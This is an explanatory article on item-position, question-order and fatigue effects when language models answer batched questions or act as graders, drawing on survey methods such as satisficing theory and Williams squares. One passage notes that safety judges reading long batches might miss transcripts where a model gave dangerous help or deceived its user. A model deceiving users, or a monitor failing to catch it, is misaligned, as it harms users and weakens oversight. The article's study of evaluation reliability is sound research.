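# Item position and fatigue effects in language model evaluations and model-graded judging

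## Kinds of position effect and how models are given items

An item position effect is a change in the answer to a question, or in the grade for a piece of work, caused by the item's place in a sequence. Survey researchers and examiners know these effects well in people. Someone who fills in a long questionnaire or marks a large stack of essays tends to take less care towards the end, and may settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one, which survey researchers call satisficing. A fatigue effect is a decline that grows with the number of items already handled, whatever those items are.

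Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questionnaires and exams, and grade student writing and the output of other models. They often receive many items at once. If a teacher pastes 100 short student answers into one prompt and asks for a mark for each, the model may grade the 80th less carefully than the first. A model has no body to tire, so "carefully" here refers to something measurable, such as the share of correct marks or the amount of text the model writes while working on each item. "Fatigue" likewise refers to a pattern in those measurements and implies nothing about feelings.

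### Four effects of order

Rearranging a prompt can change a model's answers in several ways, and most of them have nothing to do with fatigue.

One kind of position effect comes from the order of the answer choices within a single question. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, contains a question about the Latin for "ant", with the choices (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera and (C) Formicidae, which is correct. If a model gets this right, but gets it wrong when Formicidae and Apoidea are swapped, option order has changed its answer. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put census questions to 43 models, all now old, and found a tendency to pick whichever choice was labelled A. With GPT-2, the oldest of them, reversing "male" and "female" could change the population its answers described from one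 with far too many women to one with far too many men.

The order of two candidates matters when a model acts as a judge, scoring or comparing outputs. For example, a judge might read two summaries of a news article and prefer the one on top, then again prefer the one on top after the tester swaps them. Its choice depends on the position rather than the summary, which is called position bias.

A question-order effect is a change in the answer to one question because of the questions that came before it. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50% of respondents who were asked about him first and 57% of those who were asked about Gore first. Gore's rating was 68% when he came first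 and 60% when he came second, so the gap between the two men was 18 points when each was rated first and 3 points when each was rated second. One question is too few to cause fatigue, so the change came from the content of the earlier question. The same can happen with a model. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 models with pairs such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" and found that the answer to one question shifted the answer to the next.

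Item position is an item's place in the whole sequence. The teacher can put the same student answer in slot 1 or slot 80 and compare the marks. Only this comparison varies how many items the model has already handled, so it is the only one that can show fatigue. Option order and candidate order are arrangements within a single item, and they can affect the model before it has handled any other items.

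A difference between early and late slots may not be fatigue. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) followed one student answer that a human grader had marked correct. Qwen3-4B, a small model, also marked it correct when it was the only answer in the prompt. In random batches of 25, the model marked it correct in slot 8 but only partly correct in slots 14 and 15. The three batches also held different neighbours in different orders, so the slot alone may not explain the change. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe an item's context by its slot, its set of neighbours and their order. They call a grader "separable" if its verdict on every item stays the same whatever the context. A grader can fail this test without getting worse towards the end of a batch.

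### How a model reads a prompt and writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that Anthropic's *Content moderation* guide estimates at about 3.5 characters on average. To produce an answer, the model processes the whole prompt and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

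The context window is all the text a model can draw on at a given step, including its own answer so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory". On Anthropic's current models, the window holds up to a million tokens, enough for thousands of short student answers.

For a batch, meaning a set of items placed together in one prompt, the procedure has a simple mathematical form. Let x stand for the texts of all k items and y₁ to yₖ for the verdicts, in the order in which the model writes them. The probability of the full set of verdicts is then

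p(y₁, …, yₖ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

Each factor contains the texts of all the items and every verdict written so far. As Xie and Alanwar put it, a model at the twelfth of 25 items has read the other 24 and has already written eleven verdicts. The model's design allows either kind of text to influence the twelfth verdict, though neither has to.

A teacher usually marks the first essay before reading the rest, while a model that receives 100 answers in one prompt has all of them in its context before it writes the first mark. The first item in a batch is therefore marked under different conditions from an item given on its own. As the model works down the list, the number of marks it has already written grows.

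The distance between an item and its mark also shrinks for later items when all the answers come first and all the marks follow. Suppose a model reads 100 student answers of 100 tokens each, then writes a 10-token mark for each one. Answer 1 is 9,900 tokens back when the model writes its mark, while answer 80 is 2,790 tokens back. If distance were the only thing reducing accuracy, the model would mark later items more accurately, the opposite of a fatigue effect.

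A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are set in training and do not change during an answer, however long it is. Anything that resembles fatigue must therefore come from the text in the context window.

### Separate calls, conversations and batches

A call is one request to a model together with the reply. If someone sends 100 questions in 100 separate calls, the model has nothing from question 79 in front of it when it answers question 80. OpenAI's developer page *Conversation state* describes each such request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's interface works the same way by default. Fatigue effects are therefore impossible, and if the last twenty questions have a lower score, they are harder or the difference is due to chance. Reversing the list would make no difference beyond random variation. Some of that variation arises because servers process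 many prompts at once, which causes rounding differences. These alone changed between 0.5% and 2.1% of verdicts in the main harm and grading tests by Xie and Alanwar. The order of the options within a question can still distort the answer in every call.

If the same person instead puts all 100 questions into one call, everything in the previous section applies. The answer to question 80 can then depend on the other 99 questions and on the 79 earlier answers.

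A conversation with one question per turn lies in between. Because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, the program normally resends the whole history with each new question. At the 80th turn of a 100-question test, the model can see the previous 79 questions and its answers to them, but not the 20 questions still to come. This format is the closest match to a person in an interview. According to Anthropic, the reasoning that newer Claude models wrote for earlier questions also stays in the context window by default, while on many older ones the system removes it. The same questions can therefore leave very different amounts of text in the window.

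| Arrangement | In view when the model answers item 80 of 100 | Can fatigue arise? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate calls | Item 80 only | No |
| Conversation, one item per turn | Items 1–80 and the answers to items 1–79 | Yes |
| One batch of 100 items | All 100 items and the answers to items 1–79 | Yes |

Experimenters can also edit the conversation history before sending it to the model. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the model's earlier turn and then asked the next question. The two versions differed in a single token, so any change in the second answer had to come from that token.

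Studies that survey models have used all of these arrangements or close variants. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked their 25 census questions both separately and in sequence, and in the sequential version they put a summary of the model's earlier answers before each new question. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes giving the model an entire media-use questionnaire in a single call. Results from these arrangements are not interchangeable, because earlier questions can affect later answers in only some of them.

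The word "batch" has a second meaning that can cause confusion. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests together and charges half the normal price. The service handles each request independently, so a test with one question per request could not reveal fatigue, however many questions it contained.

### Benchmarks and judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) observed in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* that evaluators had mostly put one problem in each prompt. When each prompt contains only one problem, fatigue from answering earlier problems cannot affect the score.

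Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a program can score them without reading prose. In the ant example, the program begins the model's reply with "The answer is (" and allows one more token, which should be a letter. Another method, used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, skips the written answer and looks at the probabilities for the next token. If the model gives 0.40 to "A", 0.10 to "B" and 0.30 to "C", with the rest on other tokens, the scorer divides each figure by their sum of 0.80 and records 0.50, 0.125 and 0.375. These figures show small differences in probability that a single letter would hide. They also reflect any bias toward the letter "A" itself, as well as what the model has learned about ants.

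Essays, conversations and advice have no answer key of letters, and this is where judges come in. They work in three formats.

In single-item grading, the judge sees one piece of work and scores it. In an example from Anthropic's moderation guide, the prompt contains one user comment and a list of forbidden categories, and the model returns a verdict of violation or no violation. With a variant of the prompt, the model returns a risk level from 0 to 3.

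In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two candidate answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use this format to rank models. The order of the two answers can affect the judge's choice, and a tester can check for this by swapping them.

In batched grading, the judge sees many items and returns all its verdicts in one reply. The format of that reply affects whether a skipped item can be detected. In Anthropic's sample prompt for batches, every comment has an identification number, but the model lists only the comments that break a rule, so a comment it overlooked cannot be distinguished from one it examined and cleared. The prompt includes a reminder to analyse every message, but this gives no way to check that the model did. The judges that Xie and Alanwar studied had to write a digit for each item, and *PromptPack* (2026), which describes a system that labels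 advertisements, specifies a record for each item, tied to a row number. These formats make a skipped item visible, but they cannot show whether the model judged each item carefully.

Social scientists use such judges to sort social media posts by topic or stance, online platforms use them to screen comments, and advertising systems use them to tag products. Developers also use them to evaluate the safety of their models, because a round of tests can produce far more transcripts than people have time to read. A judge can flag the transcripts in which the model gave dangerous help or deceived its user. If the judge became less accurate over the course of a batch, it would be more likely to miss bad behaviour near the end.

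### Why people put many items in one prompt

The main reason is cost, since providers generally charge by the token and every separate call repeats the same instructions. Anthropic estimates that a platform with a billion 100-character posts a month would send 28.6 billion tokens of input, a figure that covers only the posts. Repeating 200 tokens of instructions for every post would add another 200 billion.

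Batching uses one set of instructions for many items. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher coding 100,000 texts on four variables. Coding one text on one variable per prompt takes 400,000 calls. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts token costs by more than 80%. They also note that published work in the social sciences almost always codes one text at a time.

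If the instructions take S tokens and each item takes L, a separate call uses S + L input tokens, while a batch of k items uses S/k + L per item. The shared instructions in *PromptPack* are about 8,500 tokens long, so a 100-token advertisement would use about 8,600 input tokens in a separate call and about 440 in a batch of 25.

Caching can provide part of the saving without batching. Providers can store the processed form of a shared opening, called a cached prefix, and charge less when later calls reuse it. Xie and Alanwar report that cached input costs at most a tenth of the normal input price for Anthropic's models and OpenAI's recent ones. At a tenth, the separate call in the example costs the equivalent of 950 tokens instead of 8,600, excluding the output and the one-time cost of storing the prefix. The batch is still cheaper, at 440 tokens without a cache and 134 with one. Long instructions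 therefore still favour batches when caching is used, but by much less than without it.

Those who recommend batching also warn about its risks. Anthropic advises users to experiment with batch size, because larger batches "might also lead to a slight decrease in quality". *PromptPack* states that when many items share a prompt, models tend to lose focus and mix up the context of one item with that of another. Loss of focus could cause a decline along the list, while mix-ups could happen anywhere in it, including between the first two items.

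## Satisficing theory and what it predicts for models

Survey researchers use satisficing theory to predict when people are likely to lose focus while answering long questionnaires. The theory starts with the work needed to answer a single question.

### Four steps to an answer

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a large interview study of American adults, asked some respondents to rate how important it is for a child to be honest, with five possible answers from "extremely important" to "not important at all". In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988), Tourangeau and Rasinski divide answering such a question into four steps.

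In the comprehension step, the respondent works out what the question means, for example by deciding whether an honest child may tell a white lie. Retrieval then brings relevant beliefs, memories and feelings to mind, though rarely all of them, and it favours those that are easiest to recall. In the judgment step, the respondent weighs this material and combines it into a view. In response selection, the respondent turns that view into one of the five answers, and may adjust the answer to fit earlier ones or to make a better impression.

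Marking an essay involves similar work. The grader reads the essay, recalls the marking criteria, weighs the strengths against the faults and converts the result into a mark.

### Weak and strong satisficing

Taking every step carefully is tiring, and respondents get little in return. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) argued that many of them settle for a satisfactory answer instead. The term "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who had described the same habit in other kinds of decision. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (Krosnick, 1991) develops the theory and distinguishes a weak form of satisficing from a strong one.

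A weak satisficer takes all four steps, but less carefully. They recall only part of the relevant material, look for reasons to accept an answer, not reject it, and stop at the first acceptable one. A strong satisficer skips retrieval and judgment and picks an answer that looks reasonable. If asked how important honesty is, a weak satisficer might think of one reason it matters and say "extremely important". A strong satisficer might say "very important" because they gave that answer to the previous question.

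According to the theory, satisficing depends on the task's difficulty and the respondent's ability and motivation. Difficulty can arise at any step. The question may have complicated wording, require a long memory search, or offer answers that poorly match the respondent's view.

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) tested these conditions on 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each experiment, a random half of the respondents heard two answers in one order and the rest heard them in reverse. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points when the interviewer read it last instead of first. The gain was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 points among those with some college education. Harder wording sharply increased the effect among people who had not been to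 college but made almost no difference among those who had. Difficulty and ability therefore seem to interact, as the theory predicts.

Motivation is the condition that links satisficing to item position. Krosnick and Alwin list reasons why people make an effort in interviews, such as self-expression, curiosity and a wish to help. They suggest that many respondents probably satisfy these desires early on and then become impatient, tired and uninterested. Answering carefully takes as much work late in the interview as it did at the start, but these respondents have less reason to do it.

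The evidence for this condition is weaker. Holbrook and colleagues found larger order effects after many earlier questions, though not within the first 20. But Gallup had not asked the same question both early and late, so the late questions may have differed in other ways. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to answer questions about children more carefully than other people, but found no such difference. Having children is only a rough measure of interest in the subject, so this result does not rule out an effect of motivation.

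### Signs of satisficing

Researchers cannot observe the four steps directly, so they look for answers that a satisficer would be likely to give:

- the first acceptable option in a list;
- agreement with a statement whatever it asserts, known as acquiescence, which Krosnick estimated at around 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025);
- the same rating for every object;
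- "don't know", from someone who could have formed an opinion;
- a random choice.

All of these can also be sincere. The question about honesty was one of thirteen about desirable qualities in a child, and almost 10% of respondents gave all thirteen qualities the same rating. Some of them may have meant it, but Krosnick and Alwin found that less educated people varied their ratings less, as they would if satisficing were part of the cause.

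Identical ratings can change a study's conclusions. Earlier research that had parents rank the qualities suggested that those who valued obedience highly tended to value independence less. In the ratings, the correlation between the two was only −0.12, but it strengthened to as much as −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed people who had given mostly identical ratings. A model that gave every essay in a batch the same mark could similarly hide real differences.

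A questionnaire's format limits which signs of satisficing can appear. The surveys in *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020) had no "don't know" option, and every participant finished because payment depended on it. The study therefore measured how much each person's answers varied.

### Why early options gain on paper and late ones by telephone

Krosnick and Alwin also used the theory to explain option order effects, in *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response order effects* (1987). When people read a list, they usually start at the top and give the first options the most thought. By the time they reach the later ones, their minds are full of thoughts about the earlier ones, and a satisficer may already have stopped. People therefore choose early options more often, which is called a primacy effect.

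When an interviewer reads the list aloud, each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the one before. Nothing interrupts their thoughts about the last option, which is also the easiest to remember. A satisficer is likely to consider it first and accept it, which produces a recency effect.

The wording of a question can change when a listener starts forming an answer. "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after the first sentence, so some people may form an opinion before they hear either option. Holbrook and colleagues found that the recency effect for such questions was about 1.5 points smaller than for questions that told people to wait for the options. They caution that people asked these questions may not have thought any harder than the others. Some may have taken the first option that matched their opinion while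 others took the last, and the two shortcuts would cancel out in the average. People may therefore show no order effect even if they didn't answer carefully.

This account makes no clear prediction for a language model, which has every option in its context before it writes anything. A model that discusses the options one by one could stop at the first acceptable one, but a model that has to answer with a single letter cannot stop early. The theory does predict that any existing preference for a position will grow stronger later in a batch.

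### Order effects without loss of effort

Question-order effects, such as the one in the Clinton and Gore poll, can occur even when respondents answer with full care. Tourangeau and Rasinski call them context effects and show how they can arise at each of the four steps.

Earlier questions can affect how people understand a later one. Support for the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress, was 12.5% after neutral questions and 27.5% after a block of questions on inflation, probably because people took it for an anti-inflation measure. At the retrieval step, questions about women's rights led to more support for legal abortion than questions about traditional values did, because the two sets of questions brought different beliefs to mind. At the judgment step, an earlier question can make a principle such as fairness relevant. About half of Americans were willing to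 admit reporters from Communist countries when that question came first, compared with nearly three quarters when it followed a question on whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. Finally, people may choose a response because it is consistent with what they have already said.

Thinking harder should make people satisfice less, but it may strengthen context effects. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that if earlier questions have biased what comes to mind, further thought may bring up more of the same.

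Standards of comparison can also change. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an experiment in which people who recalled happy events from their past then rated their present lives as less happy than did people who recalled unhappy ones. A grader who has just read four excellent essays may give an average one a lower mark than it would otherwise get. If the best essays come first in the stack, marks in the middle will fall even though the grader is as careful as before.

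Practice is another rival explanation. Someone who has answered 50 similar questions knows the format and can answer faster without loss of quality. Practice can also hurt performance, since people sometimes keep using a method that worked on earlier problems when it is no longer efficient.

Solved examples in a prompt can change how a model answers, somewhat as practice does for people. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), five examples made most models more accurate on multiple-choice questions, but in three of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2, the examples increased the bias towards certain option positions. Earlier items in a batch could have either effect, but unlike solved examples, their answers were written by the model itself and some may be wrong.

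Models are also sensitive to the other items around a question. When Xie and Alanwar reordered batches of texts, Qwen3-4B changed 32.6% of its harm ratings. When they surrounded a text with different ones, it changed 31.5%. We cannot tell from these results whether the model put less work into any item.

### From respondents to models

Linzhuo Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applied satisficing theory to models that label texts for social scientists. On this view, a model may rely on frequent patterns, such as a preference for one answer label, instead of the text it is labeling. Li asked three sizes of Llama 3.1, now an old model, what kind of contribution each of 816 biomedical papers made. Li then changed the order of the options or asked what the main contribution was not. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and the largest model was the most stable.

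Each prompt contained only one paper, so the results suggest that models take shortcuts, but not that they take more of them as they go on. The model also had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason in writing, and Li had no measure of its effort.

The theory's conditions of difficulty and ability apply to models almost literally. A tester can measure an item's difficulty by how often the model gets it wrong when it is the only item in the prompt. Ability varies between models, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found smaller effects of option position in larger models. But neither condition explains a decline along a batch, because moving an item from slot 1 to slot 80 doesn't change its inherent difficulty or the model's parameters. In people, the theory attributes such a decline to motivation and tiredness, which models don't literally have.

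The amount of text in the context window can stand in for tiredness, since it grows with every answer. A stand-in for motivation is harder to find. Two candidates are the effort setting that some developers provide, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and the wording of the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced option-position bias in almost all the models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, as the theory would predict if the bias were a shortcut.

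*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a different result for Claude Opus 5. Raising the effort setting increased the share of answers for which the model reasoned at all from 0% to 21.8%, but its choices followed option position no less often. They did so on at most one of the 18 items at any setting, so there was little position bias to reduce.

With these substitutes, the theory makes four predictions about models. In the table, effort means reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

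| Prediction if a model satisfices | Test | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per item falls with position | Put the same items in early and late slots and count the reasoning tokens for each | Practice also shortens reasoning, but accuracy should hold steady or rise |
| Harder items lose the most accuracy | Rank items by the model's error rate on each one alone, then compare early and late slots | A changed standard can also affect some items more than others, especially borderline ones |
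| Shortcut answers become more common | Count identical ratings, agreement, "don't know" and favoured option positions in each slot | A model that repeats its earlier answers for consistency also produces identical ratings |
| A fresh context restores quality | Ask the late items again in a new prompt | A new prompt also removes the context effects of earlier items |

If accuracy falls in late slots but the model writes as much reasoning as before, reduced effort is an unlikely cause, and the model may be worse at finding what it needs in a long text. If accuracy and reasoning length both fall, and mainly hard items are affected, satisficing becomes a better explanation.

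Shortcuts need to be defined for the model being tested. In a 2024 study, Tjuatja and colleagues used survey questions to test models for acquiescence and four other human biases. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports that they found models were sensitive to changes of wording but showed no consistent pattern. A tester should therefore find out which answers a model falls back on when it is unsure, then check whether those answers become more common later in the batch.

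The last prediction in the table is harder to interpret for models than for people. After a night's rest, a grader is fresh but still remembers yesterday's essays, so an improvement suggests that tiredness was the cause. A pause has no effect on a model, and a new prompt removes both the load of the earlier items and any influence of their content. To separate the two, a tester can replace the earlier items with the same number of unrelated ones of similar length. A context effect should change, while a fatigue effect should remain because it depends on how many items came before, not on their content.

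Because a model has the whole batch in context from the start, it could cut its effort from the first item. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found that reasoning per task shrank as they put more tasks in a prompt, with only a weak effect of position. Comparing early and late positions would largely miss such a cut, so the test also needs a baseline in which the model gets each item alone. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues do not know what causes the reduction. They suggest, but did not test, handing demanding steps to a model with a fresh context, which fits the last prediction.

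### Whether to call it fatigue

Several researchers use the word "fatigue" for models, but with other meanings. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define it as a gradual decline within one answer. Their index combines how much attention the model gives to the prompt, how far its internal state has moved from the starting point, and how certain it is about the next token. *Chatsparent* (2026) describes a tool that monitors the same signals and intervenes when they worsen. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) defines "fatigue capacity" as the number of words a model can write before its work falls below a chosen standard. GPT-4o mini, an old model, could write about 3,300 words with 95% of the required word replacements correct.

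These measures concern the length of an answer, so they do not show what happens as a model handles more items. Marwah and colleagues studied answers of at most 120 tokens, and their index rose sharply within the first five tokens, which is far too early to resemble the fatigue of someone near the end of a long questionnaire.

The word "fatigue" is still useful as a short name for a decline that grows with the amount of work done. Engineers speak of metal fatigue without attributing feelings to metal. The word also points testers to methods that survey researchers have used for decades, including many that can distinguish a real decline from an effect of question order.

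The main objection to the term "fatigue" is that readers may take it literally. Marwah and colleagues chose it as an analogy and warn that a literal reading could mislead users about what models are. It could also mislead them about remedies, since a model needs a different context rather than rest. The term also suggests a single cause when there may be several, such as shorter reasoning, difficulty with long inputs and the influence of earlier answers.

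"Fatigue effect" is a reasonable label for a measured decline, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation. "Satisficing" is a stronger claim because it implies that the model could have given a better answer but did less work than that answer needed. Testers can check whether the model could have done better by giving it the same item alone, as Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues did when they selected tasks that each model had solved in all three attempts. Showing that the model did too little work requires evidence that it reasoned less and that more reasoning would have corrected the answer.

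## Split-ballot and randomized-order designs

Before asking why late answers are worse, a researcher has to show that their position makes them worse. Suppose 400 students take a test of four questions, always in the same order, and 90% answer question 1 correctly, 80% question 2, 70% question 3 and 60% question 4. The students may have tired, or the later questions may be harder. Because every student saw question 4 last, a researcher can't use the scores to tell fatigue from difficulty, and testing more students in the same order wouldn't help.

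The effect of a question's position can also be mistaken for difficulty. According to *Effect of Fatigue and Item Order On Students' Performance*, test developers may underestimate a new question's difficulty if they try it out near the start of a test and overestimate it if they try it out near the end. Researchers avoid both errors by randomly assigning people different question orders.

### The split ballot

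In a split-ballot design, random groups of respondents get different versions of a questionnaire. The groups should be alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the versions must be the cause. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 1984) reports data from over 200 such experiments in 34 surveys.

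In one of their experiments, interviewers asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7% of respondents said yes. When it followed a question about abortion in the case of a likely birth defect, 48.1% said yes. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment about 35 years later and still found a gap of 10.2 points among 1,963 Americans.

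A split ballot shows that order matters, but the totals do not show why. One explanation for the abortion result is subtraction, in which people who have just approved of abortion for birth defects leave that reason out when they consider the married woman. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith checked this by dividing respondents by their answer on birth defects. Support for the married woman fell by 13.1 points among those who had approved and by 12.8 points among those who had not, although the second group had no such reason to subtract. That group had only about 50 people in each version, so the check is rough. Smith complains that most of the nearly 100 studies of question order never looked beyond the totals.

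To detect fatigue, researchers have to move a question by much more than one place. Rahman, Bloem and Bellemare (2025), in *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare*, asked 3,931 people in Bangladesh about their household's possessions either about 5 or about 70 minutes into a survey. A "yes" to any of 41 kinds of possession led to two more questions, so tired respondents could save time by saying "no". The two groups reported similar possessions overall.

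Even a clear difference would have shown only the net effect of fatigue and growing familiarity with the survey. To test for fatigue directly, Rahman and colleagues suggest keeping the order fixed and randomly assigning people more or less demanding questions before the block of interest. If the demanding questions lead to worse answers in that block, fatigue becomes a more likely cause.

### Rotation and full randomization

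Test designers can rotate blocks of questions so that each block comes early for some people and late for others. Rose, Nagy and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, analysed a German test with blocks on reading, mathematics and science. The test used all six possible orders of the three blocks. Questions also changed places within their blocks, so a mathematics question could appear anywhere from 1st to 33rd.

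Full randomization gives each respondent a separate shuffle of all the items. Thirty items have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders, so two people will almost never get the same one. Loiacono and Wilson (2020), in *Do We Truly Sacrifice Truth for Simplicity*, explain that this was impractical on paper but that common survey software now does it automatically. They found no significant increase in frustration or fatigue compared with shuffling only within topics, although some researchers had expected the jumps between topics to annoy people.

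### Latin and Williams squares

Shuffling balances positions only on average, so in a small study one item may land near the end more often than the others by chance. A Latin square prevents this by using as many orders as there are items and putting each item in each position exactly once. For four items, the easiest way to build one is to start with 1 2 3 4 and repeatedly move the first item to the end, which gives 2 3 4 1, 3 4 1 2, and 4 1 2 3.

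In this square, item 2 comes directly after item 1 in three of the four orders and comes first in the other. If item 1 contains a hint for item 2, people will do better on item 2 in every position except the first, and the effect of the hint will look like an effect of position.

A Williams square also balances the neighbours. This is the one for four items, as Wiekvoet's *Creating Williams designs with even number of products* prints it:

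| | 1st position | 2nd position | 3rd position | 4th position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Order B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Order C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Order D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each column contains 1, 2, 3 and 4 once, so each item takes each position once. The adjacent pairs in each row are 1–2, 2–4 and 4–3 in order A; 2–3, 3–1 and 1–4 in order B; 3–4, 4–2 and 2–1 in order C; and 4–1, 1–3 and 3–2 in order D. Each of the twelve ordered pairs that four items can form occurs once.

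The square is named after Williams, who showed in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (1949) that an even number of items, n, needs n orders and an odd number needs 2n. A batch of 24 therefore needs 24 orders, and a batch of 25 needs 50. These designs balance only the immediately preceding item. Williams also gave designs that balance items further back, but they exist only for certain numbers of items and need n(n − 1) orders, which is 600 for a batch of 25.

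The Williams square resolves the question about the 400 students. Suppose 100 students take the test in each order, and position has no effect. Each question then comes first equally often, so the average score in first place is (90 + 80 + 70 + 60) / 4 = 75%. The average is also 75% in every other place.

A fixed order can also hide a real decline. If students lose 5 points with each later position but the test starts with the hardest question, the easier questions that follow can offset the loss.

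| Place | Easiest first, no fatigue | Williams square, no fatigue | Hardest first, with fatigue | Williams square, with fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 2nd | 80% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| 3rd | 70% | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 4th | 60% | 75% | 75% | 60% |

When the easiest question comes first, scores fall by 30 points although nobody is tired. When the hardest comes first, scores rise by 15 points even though fatigue lowers them by 15 points by the last place. The Williams square measures the effect of fatigue correctly in both cases, apart from chance variation, which the table omits.

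### A slope for position

Test researchers usually measure the effect of position with a statistical model. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 73% chance has log-odds of about 1. The basic model is

log-odds of a correct answer = item easiness + respondent ability + slope × position,

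where position runs from 0 for the first place to 1 for the last. A negative slope means that the same person does worse on the same item when it comes later.

Rose and colleagues estimated slopes of −0.487 for science and −0.224 for reading. With these slopes, someone with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when it comes first would have a 38% chance in science and a 44% chance in reading when it comes last. A 95% chance in science would fall only to 92%, because a given change in log-odds changes a probability less when the probability is near 0% or 100%.

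If every item always has the same position, the data can't determine the slope in the formula. We could make the slope steeper and raise the easiness of each later item to match, and every predicted score would stay the same.

Describing the effect of position with a single slope is a simplification. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes results from the Graduate Record Exam, an American admissions test, in which placing an item later changed its share of correct answers by between −17 and +3 points, depending on the item. Trendtel and Robitzsch (2021), in *A Bayesian item response model for examining item position effects*, use a model in which the effect can differ between people and need not be linear.

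Rose and colleagues found a more serious problem with their slopes: the effect of position depended on which subject came first. Compared with reading questions in the first block, those in the second had log-odds 0.43 lower when they followed mathematics but 0.30 higher when they followed science. The position was the same in both cases, so the number of questions already answered cannot explain the difference. A model with terms for block order fitted the data better than the slopes did, and position within a block made little difference. Researchers using only one order could have reported either a fatigue effect or its opposite.

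Earlier verdicts can matter in the same way when a language model is the judge. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Li and Ding therefore model the log-odds of acceptance as

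quality of the proposal + effect of earlier verdicts + effect of being first + strictness in this batch.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, being first added about 1.9 to the log-odds. A straight line fitted to such data could slope downwards even if nothing changed after the first few proposals. Li and Ding's model has no slope for position, but a tester looking for fatigue could add one and keep the other terms, so that the advantage of being first is not mistaken for a gradual decline.

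### The limits of randomization

Randomizing the order makes the average effect of position measurable and spreads it evenly over the items, but does not remove it from any single answer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash is less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting another than right after rejecting one. Over 200 shuffles this effect evens out between proposals, but a proposal judged only once can still be helped or hurt by the decision before it.

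The orders also have to vary. Li and Ding warn against using one random order for every batch, because each item then stays in the same position, as it would in a fixed order. A single shuffle is enough only when it spreads different items across many batches, so that each position gets a random sample of items. Pipal and colleagues shuffled their texts once and kept that order in every condition, which suits their question because the order then cannot explain a difference between batch sizes.

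Averaging acceptance rates can mislead even when the shuffling is perfect. Suppose one group has two proposals with log-odds of acceptance of −2.5 and 1.5, and another has two with −0.5 each. The average log-odds are the same, but the first group's average chance of acceptance is 45% and the second's is 38%. In simulations by Li and Ding, comparing average acceptance rates favoured the more varied of two equally good groups 83% of the time with 30 batches and 98% with 150. They recommend comparing the quality estimates from their model instead. The simple average can still be used to find which group gets more acceptances, but not to compare quality defined by log-odds.

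### The same designs with models

Human studies have to spread items over different people, because someone who sees a question twice may remember it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), human participants both solved problems and graded solutions, so the researchers divided 60 problems into four sets and used a Latin square to ensure that nobody saw the same problem in two tasks. Half solved first and half graded first, to control for fatigue.

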